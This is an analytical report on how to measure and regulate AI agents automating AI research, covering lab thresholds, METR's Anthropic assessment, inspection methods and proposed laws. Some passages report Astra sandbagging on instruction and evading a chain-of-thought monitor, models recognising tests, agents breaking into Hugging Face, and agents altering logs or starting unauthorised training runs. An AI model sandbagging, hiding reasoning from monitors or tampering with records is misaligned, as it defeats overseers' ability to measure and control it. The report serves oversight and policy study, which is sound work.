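Anthropic has found it increasingly difficult to judge whether its own models can do AI research. Its policy had a threshold for AI that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The old one had committed Anthropic to stop training at certain thresholds unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge, partly because an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies on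 regular risk reports and sets rules for outside review of them.

In April, Anthropic clarified that its new threshold meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, and could speed up progress by much less if experiments had to wait for chips. No test of an individual agent can show whether this threshold has been met. When Anthropic said in November that it had met the threshold, it relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

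*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more concrete definition. It counts agents as having automated most of a company's research and engineering when giving them up would reduce productivity more than laying off half of the company's software engineers and researchers. Managers could estimate this, perhaps by having some teams work without agents for a week. But the result would depend on the company as much as on the agent, since a firm that had reorganised its work around agents would lose more productivity than one that had just bought them. Clymer and colleagues intended their thresholds as an aid to discussion, "not triggers for action".

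### The dispute over OpenAI's Critical threshold

The May 2026 essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI would halt too late. One of the two conditions for halting is that progress runs at five times its 2024 pace for several months. If "several" means six, OpenAI would have made two and a half years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before it had to stop (the essay rounds this up to three). By then, the pace might also be well above five times that of 2024. The other condition, a superhuman research scientist, would not give much warning either.

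The essay also argues that nobody could tell when OpenAI had crossed the line. The framework does not define a generation of models or explain how to compare the progress between two releases. Measurements of progress are also imprecise. Epoch AI's estimate of how long training methods take to double in efficiency ranges from 4.5 to 14.3 months, about a threefold spread. A fivefold acceleration should eventually be detectable despite this uncertainty, but a company could dispute it for months.

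Another clause lets OpenAI relax its own safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without similar safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor, and conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The essay calls this an escape hatch because OpenAI itself would make that last judgment.

The most practical complaint is that, according to the essay, the GPT-5.5 system card names outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and deliberate underperformance, but none for self-improvement. The Astra card has the same gap. Two outside organisations, SecureBio and Irregular, tested the model's biology and hacking abilities, but the self-improvement section describes only OpenAI's own tests.

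Outsiders could do this testing. SecureBio had Astra rebuild biological AI models from the papers that described them, and a version of Astra without the usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Reproducing an AI model from a paper is an AI research task, although the card reports it under biology. But tests that use a company's own bugs or chips would require outsiders to see some of its most valuable secrets.

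As a replacement, the essay proposes that development should halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, and that an independent body should do the assessment. A good researcher needs roughly two months to write a paper for a leading conference. The proposal is clearer than OpenAI's wording, but METR could not yet apply it. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, more than 20 times the 16 hours at which METR's measurements become unreliable. METR would need tasks that long, and would have to pay skilled people to spend months on them. If the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months, as the essay assumes, it would grow from 16 hours to 350 in about 16 months, so METR would have to start building such tasks long before agents could complete them.

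OpenAI has begun to revise its rules, though for other reasons. In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes new monitoring and security measures but no change to the self-improvement threshold. More recently, OpenAI has called for all leading developers to share thresholds, and suggested using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model reaches one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company has not said where the thresholds should be.

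### What the tests leave out

Every test described here comes with a goal and a way to score the result. Even ResearchGym, which leaves the method open, provides the question. No published test measures whether an agent would pick a question worth a year of a laboratory's time. Such a test would be hard to build, because people disagree about which questions are worth that time and may not find out who was right for years.

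Real projects are also longer and less tidy than test tasks. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when testers judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. Code can pass every check and still be too badly organised to use. METR also measures a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to the project, as an agent usually is. An employee who already knew the code would finish sooner, so an agent that can do two-hour tasks by METR's measure may save that employee much less than two hours.

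Tests can also understate what an agent will be able to do later. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, longer runs, extra training or different scaffolding could bring out abilities that its testers missed. The MLE-bench agent doubled its success rate when it had eight attempts instead of one. An agent could therefore be below a legal limit at release and above it six months later, even if nobody had retrained the model. A regulator would have to repeat the test whenever the tools around a model improved.

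### Models that suspect a test

Models increasingly recognise that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in one alignment evaluation, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in such an evaluation. Forkast reports that another tester, Apollo Research, found signs of this awareness in 41% of Astra's responses when the model reasoned at length. The change has been quick. Uuk and colleagues judged that the evidence on models released up to mid-2025 leaned slightly against situational awareness, a broader property that includes a model's knowledge of itself. They warned that this result depended heavily on how researchers measured the property.

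The 96% figure is a serious problem for alignment tests, which measure what a model chooses to do, because a model can behave well just for the test. Capability tests measure what a model can do, and suspecting a test does not help a model find a bug it could not otherwise find. If an agent makes a training program 10 times as fast without cheating, it has that ability, whether or not it thought it was being tested. A model that considers whether it is being tested may also still do its best.

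If a model that suspects it is being tested does worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, capability tests will understate what it can do. To find out whether Astra could sandbag, OpenAI instructed it to do so. Its accuracy on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Monorepo-Bench, the retired programming test, it caught none of Astra's deliberate failures. A monitor from OpenAI's production system, which also saw the agent's actions, caught about 2% of them. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model if it tried to sandbag covertly.

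Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it has ever held back on its own initiative. Even so, a low score is now weaker evidence of inability. A company that wanted to keep its model below a legal limit could also train it to do badly on the relevant tasks, or make little effort to get its best performance. Outside testers can reduce this risk by retraining a copy of the model on similar tasks and checking whether its score jumps, but this requires far more access than an ordinary customer has.

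### Could a pass mark be a legal line?

A regulator can reasonably treat an agent as able to do AI research if an independent tester finds that it can carry out a demanding research project and checks that it did not cheat. A score below the pass mark should not exempt an agent from restriction, because the agent may do better with more attempts or better tools, or may have held back during the test.

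A law should also avoid naming a particular test. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and called it nearly saturated in February, and few legislatures can amend a statute that quickly. A legislature could instead describe the ability in general terms, such as completing a research project that would take an expert a month, and let an agency choose and replace the tests. The agency would have to specify the success rate, the number of attempts and the computing power, and keep the tasks secret so that developers could not train on them. It would also need a margin of error, because otherwise a difference of a few bugs could decide whether a product was legal.

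The tests mostly measure programming, experimentation and debugging, so even a well-designed pass mark would eventually cover the coding agents that banks and hospitals use. A regulator can use scores to decide which agents deserve attention, but it would have to look at the companies that run an agent to find out whether that agent is speeding up AI development.

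## How can outsiders tell that a company is using agents for AI research?

A company's use of its agents is in some ways better evidence of what they can do than a test score. Inside the company, an agent can use real code and thousands of chips, whereas in a test somebody else picks the task, the time limit and the budget. Sandbagging is also less of a worry, because an agent that held back in its daily work would not speed up the research.

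Outsiders can't see most of the AI research that a company does with agents. It happens on the company's own network, often with models the public has not heard of. Anthropic's staff, for example, were using Mythos Preview before the company announced it. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. That reading doesn't hold once the unreleased models are included, and adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. Outsiders who wait for each release will therefore notice an acceleration late.

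### What the companies publish

Most public figures on internal use come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three regular measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the first result in September. OpenAI published its own data that month. It also wants the law to require all AI companies to disclose such data, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

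| Measure | Company | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new code written by AI | Anthropic | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code added per engineer per day | Anthropic | The 2024 level | 8 times that level, second quarter of 2026 |
| Share of research and development led by AI | Anthropic | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Agent workdays per human workday | OpenAI | Below 1, before June 2026 | 3.1, mid-August 2026 |

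The share of code written by AI is easy to collect but is weak evidence of faster research. It depends on what the company counts. The figure of 90% or more that Anthropic's leaders also quote, for example, includes scripts and experimental code. The share can't rise above 100%, so it will soon stop showing change. A bank could report 80% without doing any AI research. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even at 90%, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

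Even when the extra code is useful, doubling it may not double progress. Suppose a team writes the code for ten experiments a month and has enough chips to run ten. With agents, it writes the code for twenty. If it gets no more chips, it can run only ten and gains only by choosing better ones. If it gets twice the chips, it can run all twenty, but the second ten are ideas it used to reject. If the first ten usually yield two improvements and the second ten yield one, twice the code produces one and a half times the progress.

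Anthropic accepts that its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thinks the figure is still informative. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of research needs a fixed amount of coding and other work, then even instant coding could only double their output of code. Since that output rose eightfold, either the other work has sped up too, or engineers now produce much more code for each piece of research. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusions.

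The share of research led by AI is closer to what a regulator needs, but it depends on how the company divides its work into tasks and what it counts as leading one. It also isn't a direct measure of speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be higher, since people also use AI for the other 74%, or lower, if AI leads the less important tasks.

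Agent workdays measure how long agents run, regardless of what they produce. A researcher who leaves four agents running for eight hours adds four workdays to the total, even if all four get stuck. A new model that did the same work in half the time would halve the figure. OpenAI also reports spending. In mid-August, its median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day. An auditor can check these figures against usage records, but the figures fall whenever the company cuts its prices. Fortune (2026) also reports that experiments per researcher reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. This count is a closer measure of research output than running time, but agents may also run many experiments that nobody would have bothered with before.

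### Measuring the acceleration factor

The acceleration factor is how many times faster AI progress is with AI help than without it. It is the most relevant of these measures but also the hardest to obtain, because no one can observe how fast Anthropic would progress without AI.

One method is to ask the staff. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, whose median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey cited there provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and noted that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*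 called the evidence on Mythos's effect "extremely limited" and argued that AI companies could do much better.

A controlled experiment that compares how long developers take on tasks with and without AI would avoid this problem. METR (2026) ran such a study and reported in February that the method was becoming unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the study is likely to understate the benefit. It also missed many of the heaviest users.

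A correct figure for staff productivity would still have to be converted into progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses this formula, in which each quantity is a multiple of its starting level:

progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If the staff work four times as fast with the same chips, progress is about 2.1 times as fast. To double the speed of progress without more chips, they would have to work about 3.5 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, so these figures are rough.

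### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of the question so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

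The main public evidence is that the test scores of Anthropic's models have been rising faster. Anthropic tracks these scores with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. METR found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate is sensitive to METR's analytical choices, and other reasonable ones gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. After also weighing the internal evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between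 March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

A faster trend does not show that AI caused the acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method can therefore produce an acceleration of this size without much help from agents. But METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so the new acceleration is in addition to the one in 2024.

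METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration. It guesses that AI help accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though it calls this estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI help accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without that extra help would be about 1.2 times the old pace.

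Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the 80% is too high. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips for running experiments, as opposed to training, and some of the extra progress comes from those chips. If AI doubles the effective labour and Anthropic also doubles its research compute, Greenblatt's formula gives twice the progress, but the extra labour alone would have raised progress by only 46%. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

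Whether to count those chips depends on the purpose of the estimate. If Anthropic bought them only because agents could use them, a ban on agents would also remove much of the chips' benefit, so METR's higher figure may be the better guide for a regulator considering such a ban. Tadepalli's division is more informative for a regulator deciding whether to limit compute. His argument also assumes that Anthropic increased its research compute in step with AI help, which someone with access to the company's records could check.

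Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Researchers at Anthropic did describe "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but it warned that Anthropic's tests were increasingly saturated and might be weak evidence about messier work.

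### What Anthropic kept back

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe them in general terms. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the information could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, since any competitor would value a list of what works in training, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position.

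Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. The omission is awkward because compute allocation is one of the three measures Anthropic proposed for the whole industry.

There is some reason to trust METR on the parts that readers can't see. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they let it use their models for free. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were not confirming their own forecast. But unlike an inspector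 with legal powers, METR depends on the companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

### Anthropic's threshold announcement

METR also reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August, which acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up did exceed a factor of two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

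METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed.

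On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The statement appeared in an amended S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. The decision rested partly on what the company expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy allows this because the threshold applies when the company either observes or expects the acceleration.

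A threshold that includes expected acceleration can give earlier warning than one based only on acceleration that has already happened. But outsiders cannot check an expectation without the forecasts behind it, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw. Observing the acceleration would not have settled the matter either, because when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, nobody can show whether a company is at 1.97 or 2.03. A legal duty that begins at exactly 2 would therefore leave the company much discretion over when it applied.

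### What an inspector could check

An inspector could begin with a company's records of chip use. A large company uses scheduling software that decides which job runs on which chips and records who started each job and how long it ran. The inspector could use these records to work out how much compute went to large training runs, experiments and customers. Electricity bills and purchase records would show whether the company had left out a whole group of machines. The stated purpose of each job would be harder to verify, because a team might list an experiment under safety even though its result also made the model more capable.

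Agent logs record what a person asked for, which commands the agent ran and which files it changed. Nobody could read them all, but if 26% of sessions involved AI research, a random sample of 400 would be enough to estimate that share to within about four percentage points, provided the inspector could classify each session correctly. The inspector should choose the sample. To check that the logs are complete, the inspector should also pick training jobs at random and ask for the agent sessions that led to them.

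The company controls the logs, and its monitoring may have gaps. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. Separate records of chip use would help, because an agent that altered its own log to hide its activity would also have to alter the scheduler's log.

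Staff can explain what the records leave out, such as whether an agent chose an experiment or only carried it out. Asking about particular events would probably produce better answers than asking how many times more productive the agents make staff. An inspector could ask each researcher who had the idea for their last three experiments, who wrote the code and who decided that the result was sound. Past outages would also be useful evidence. If the agents stopped working for a day and the number of new experiments fell by two thirds, that would be better evidence of the company's dependence on them than most surveys.

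Whistleblowers matter most when a company is hiding something, such as an undeclared model or a research group listed in the accounts as customer support. Anthropic warns that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", but hiding one from the employees who run it is much harder. An inspector can use a tip to decide which records to request, though not to measure how fast research is going.

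Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk staff. This would allow continuous checks instead of a single eleven-week visit. But unless the evaluators can also publish their findings, the public will still have to trust them.

### Does fixing a bug count as AI research?

All these checks require a rule for what counts as AI research. An agent might spend an afternoon finding and fixing a bug in a data loader, the program that feeds examples to the chips during training. If the bug had left the chips idle a fifth of the time, the fix would shorten a 60-day training run on 10,000 chips to 48 days.

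This is clearly AI research on a broad definition, since it reduces the compute needed to train a model. But the agent's work might use ten chip-hours, while the repair saves 2.88 million. A regulator would record almost nothing if they counted only the compute the agent used, but if they counted the whole training run, they would attribute 11.5 million chip-hours to an agent that had changed a few lines of code. Compute is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent contributed, though it's a good measure of how much research a company can do.

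Excluding such repairs as routine engineering, as lawmakers might prefer, would leave out much of what agents do for AI companies. Anthropic describes most progress as incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Suppose a company's agents work 1,000 hours, of which 200 go to new training methods, 500 to repairing the software for training and experiments, and 300 to customer products. The agents spend 20% of their time on AI research if repairs don't count and 70% if they do. Two companies could therefore publish very different figures for the same work if only one of them counted repairs.

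But a rule that counted every repair would be too broad. A hospital that trains a small model to read scans may use the same data loader and have the same bug. Some repairs at AI companies aren't AI research either. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce errors in the service that connects customers' software to Anthropic's models. The supervising engineer thought this work would have taken a person four years. In the logs, those fixes might look much like repairs to a training program.

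A workable rule would count a fix only if the repaired software trains or tests models above a certain size, so the hospital's fix would not count. If several teams share a program, the company could divide the agent's hours among them in proportion to their use, as accountants do with rent. A company might still try to classify other work as exempt, but an inspector could check its accounts against the scheduler's records.

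Agents also use compute while they work, and on the chips this looks the same as answering customers. If a company reported all such use as customer service, its accounts would omit thousands of research agents. Training data is similarly hard to classify, because a model may write millions of worked solutions months before anyone decides to train on them. A compute cap, such as the one proposed in California, or a federal monitoring bill would need rules for both cases.

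### Small developers and downloadable models

These methods work best at companies with thousands of staff and enormous data centres. A start-up with ten people and a few dozen rented chips leaves far fewer traces. Its cloud provider knows who is paying and how many chips are busy, but it usually doesn't know whether the chips are training a better language model or analysing medical scans. If the start-up owns its chips and runs a downloadable model on them, no outside company has any record of what its agents do. Download counts show how popular a model is, but not what people use it for.

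This matters less than it might seem, because small developers can't do most of what makes automated research at a leading company worrying. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies devote something like 10,000 times as much compute to their own use of AI as ordinary customers use. A small team can still find a better training method on a single chip, but a large company that adopts the method must then test it at scale, where an inspector could see the test.

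Mid-sized developers are harder to spot, because a company with several thousand chips could run a serious automated research programme without attracting the attention that Anthropic and OpenAI do. Cloud providers could report customers who rent that many chips for months, and chip makers could report large sales. A regulator could also watch for models that are much better than their training compute would suggest. Such a model might come from automated research, but its developer might equally have trained it on a stronger model's outputs or had a good idea, so the regulator would still need to see the developer's records.

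## Where do proposed treaties and laws draw the line?

Researchers and lawmakers have written several proposals that would restrict automated AI research, none of which is in force. They share much of their reasoning but differ in what triggers the restriction: the size of a training run, the subject of the research, the lack of human approval, the ability of the finished system, or the way a company uses its own models. The trigger determines which systems a proposal covers, and that coverage does not always match the proposal's stated aim.

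### Training size and research topic

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call for a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent the development of superintelligence, which they define as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". They also want to stop progress earlier, before AI can automate AI research. Their agreement limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, rather than testing whether the model can automate AI research.

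The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no permission. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than 16 H100 chips provide. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one.

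*Article IV* of a draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would ban any "training run exceeding 1e24 FLOP or any post-training run exceeding 1e23 FLOP". Post-training is the later phase in which developers turn a model that continues text into a useful assistant or agent. The limits are low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two downloadable models from 2025, took four to five times as much computation as the treaty would allow.

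A limit on training size applies regardless of a model's purpose, so the drafters had to add exceptions. The treaty's executive council could exempt activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology by a two-thirds vote, even above 10^24 FLOP. Small narrow applications would not need permission. Requiring it for large ones is stricter than the promise to leave narrow applications alone, but the council would have to consider only the few that are very large.

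The training limits also apply only to new models. Scher and colleagues want people to keep access to safe current AI applications, so a company could presumably keep running many of its existing models. The models available when they wrote in 2025 could do little research by themselves, but the agents of late 2026 can do far more. A later agreement would therefore leave more capable agents in use.

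A fixed limit would also become less strict over time. If software efficiency kept improving by a factor of 2.5 a year, as Tadepalli estimates, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP three years from now would be about as capable as one trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP today. Scher and colleagues expect this problem, so their agreement also restricts research.

*Article VIII* of the If Anyone Builds It treaty covers a broad range of research. It includes better methods for creating frontier models if they "would improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use", as well as the design of better AI chips, training methods for consumer hardware, and kinds of AI other than machine learning. An international body would classify each activity as Controlled, meaning governments would monitor it, or Banned. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research.

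This restriction depends on the subject of the research, not on who does it, so it would cover a human mathematician as well as an AI agent. It is therefore much broader than a restriction on agents, but it also makes one of the hardest cases easier to handle. Nobody would have to decide whether Google's AlphaEvolve is a general system. The restriction would cover using AlphaEvolve to shorten Gemini's training or improve an AI chip, but not using it to plan warehouse routes.

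The drawback is that small improvements to software can count as research. Repairing the faulty data loader from the earlier example makes AI development more efficient, so an engineer who does this for a frontier model might need to report it. Read literally, the clause on other kinds of AI might cover a new search method for a chess engine, since classical chess programs search through possible moves without machine learning. The international body could rule out such readings and propose changes to the categories, so the treaty's scope would depend heavily on its decisions.

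### Human approval

In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, proposed a different kind of limit. As Clymer and colleagues restate it, AI should be unable to improve itself or another system without "explicit human approval and assistance". A rule that covered only self-improvement might miss the agents that companies use for research, which mostly work on new models and seldom change themselves.

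This red line needs a definition of approval, though not a measure of size or generality, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria are unclear. In Anthropic's project on supervising stronger models, people set the problem and the scoring rules but left every experiment to the agents. The project crossed the line repeatedly if a person has to approve each experiment. If one approval at the start is enough, it complied, as does most of what AI companies do today.

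The word "assistance" suggests that a person must contribute something beyond consent, though how much is unclear. The statement also restricts what a system is able to do, which is stricter than restricting what it does. A coding agent with access to a few chips can train a small model whenever its permissions allow, even if no customer asks it to. Taken literally, the red line would require technical barriers in ordinary products. A more practical version would require the owners of frontier systems to set permissions that prevent an agent from starting such work until a named person has agreed.

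Clymer and colleagues recommend four safeguards for companies that automate their research, rather than a ban on automated research. Once agents do most of a company's research and engineering, the company should still understand every safety-relevant detail of how it trains and tests its models. It should also be able to notice when an agent misuses large amounts of compute, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run.

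The other two safeguards should be in place by the time agents could dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic abilities. A company should promptly tell its government about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research. It should also have security strong enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing its most important software.

Clymer and colleagues define this more dangerous stage as the point when agents can acquire catastrophic abilities, meaning abilities sufficient to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. The agents must be able to do this quickly, for example within a year, with help from at most a handful of people with ordinary technical skills and with less than 100 times the compute of a frontier training run. Agents may never reach this stage, but the definition makes clear what a government should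 worry about. It would be a poor trigger for a law, because the only conclusive proof would be an agent that had already acquired the abilities.

The safeguards are also voluntary and take time to put in place. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. By comparison, AI came to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research within five months of 2026.

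### Superintelligence and the problem with banning an outcome

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. The ban would depend on what the finished system can do. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a similar ban until there was strong public support for developing superintelligence and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do so safely.

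A ban on superintelligence, if defined as AI that is better than people at all cognitive tasks, wouldn't need a list of exceptions for narrow applications such as programs that read medical scans. It would also allow today's research agents. A company could hand its whole research programme to agents and stay within the law as long as each new model was still worse than people at some cognitive task. Anyone who fears the feedback loop would want the restriction to apply well before AI surpasses people at everything.

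A ban on an outcome also raises a legal objection, because it specifies the result developers must avoid but not the actions that lead to it. A company that starts a training run can't be sure what the model will be able to do, since models sometimes acquire unplanned abilities. If the penalties are criminal, an American court may strike the law down as too vague, because people must be able to tell in advance what a criminal law forbids. Prosecutors would also have difficulty, because they could prove the offence only by testing the finished system, after somebody had already built what lawmakers wanted to prevent.

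Laws in other fields can ban an outcome, such as a factory poisoning a river, without listing every way to cause it. People can recognise a poisoned river, and a country survives it while the courts settle the case. But people might not recognise superintelligence, and a country might not survive it long enough for a court to rule.

Lawmakers could ban attempts to build superintelligence as well as superintelligence itself. According to Scher and colleagues, many AI companies openly aim to build systems that surpass people at all cognitive tasks, so intent would be easy to prove, at least until the companies changed their stated goals. A more reliable approach is to let an agency set requirements that a company can check before it starts building a system, such as a training size, a test score on the previous model, or a permit. The purpose of the law would still be to prevent superintelligence,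 but the agency's requirements would determine what companies could build.

### Bans on self-improvement

As of 29 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was planning to introduce a bill that would ban recursively self-improving models. It would also ban any model that, without human involvement, alters its own main goals or the controls that contain it or shut it down. Developers would have to wait until the federal government had set up safeguards and a new agency had approved the activity. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*, describes the bill from a summary that Khanna gave to CNBC.

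The ban on changing shutdown controls would be fairly easy to apply, because an investigator could check the records to see whether an agent had made such a change, without deciding what counts as AI research. The ban on self-improvement is much harder to interpret. It could cover only models that improve themselves without people, which no company reports having, or it could cover any model that helps to build its successor. The broader reading would include nearly all frontier development, such as the use of AlphaEvolve to slightly reduce Gemini's training time.

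Khanna's proposed agency might matter more than the ban. It would license the training and deployment of models, with a focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Independent auditors inside each company would report to it. The agency could refuse a licence to a dangerous general agent without proving that the agent improved itself.

KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that California lawmakers introduced a package of bills on 7 December that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) attributes the moratorium to State Senator Jerry McNerney and describes it as a pause on developing recursive self-improvement technology. The bill is SB 11.

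A pause on developing AI agents that can assist AI research could be even broader than a ban on using them, because much of the work that improves these agents also has other purposes. Better memory lets an agent run longer experiments and handle longer insurance claims. A company could reasonably say it built the memory for insurers, then use it for its own AI research.

All these bills need a way to tell self-improvement from routine development. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has tried to draw this distinction, which is difficult because the same bug fix may serve either purpose.

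One possible test is whether the improved model goes on to do AI research. This would exempt hospitals and banks whose agents train models for other work, such as a hospital model that reads scans. It would cover Anthropic's agents if they improved the training of the next Claude and that model then took over their work, because each model would be helping to build its successor. The test would still cover every repair to the next Claude's training software, however minor.

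A lawmaker could narrow the test with a second condition, for example that no person reviewed the change before it took effect. But companies could then escape the law by having somebody approve each change, and that approval may mean little if reviewers go along with their agents, as people usually did in the trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite. The law would have to require reviewers with enough time and independent information to reject a change, and perhaps a record of how often they did so.

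### Limits on how companies use their own models

Another bill in the California package, SB 27, avoids some of these difficulties by regulating how a few companies use their computers. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it as the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, and Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide computing resources among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the reports.

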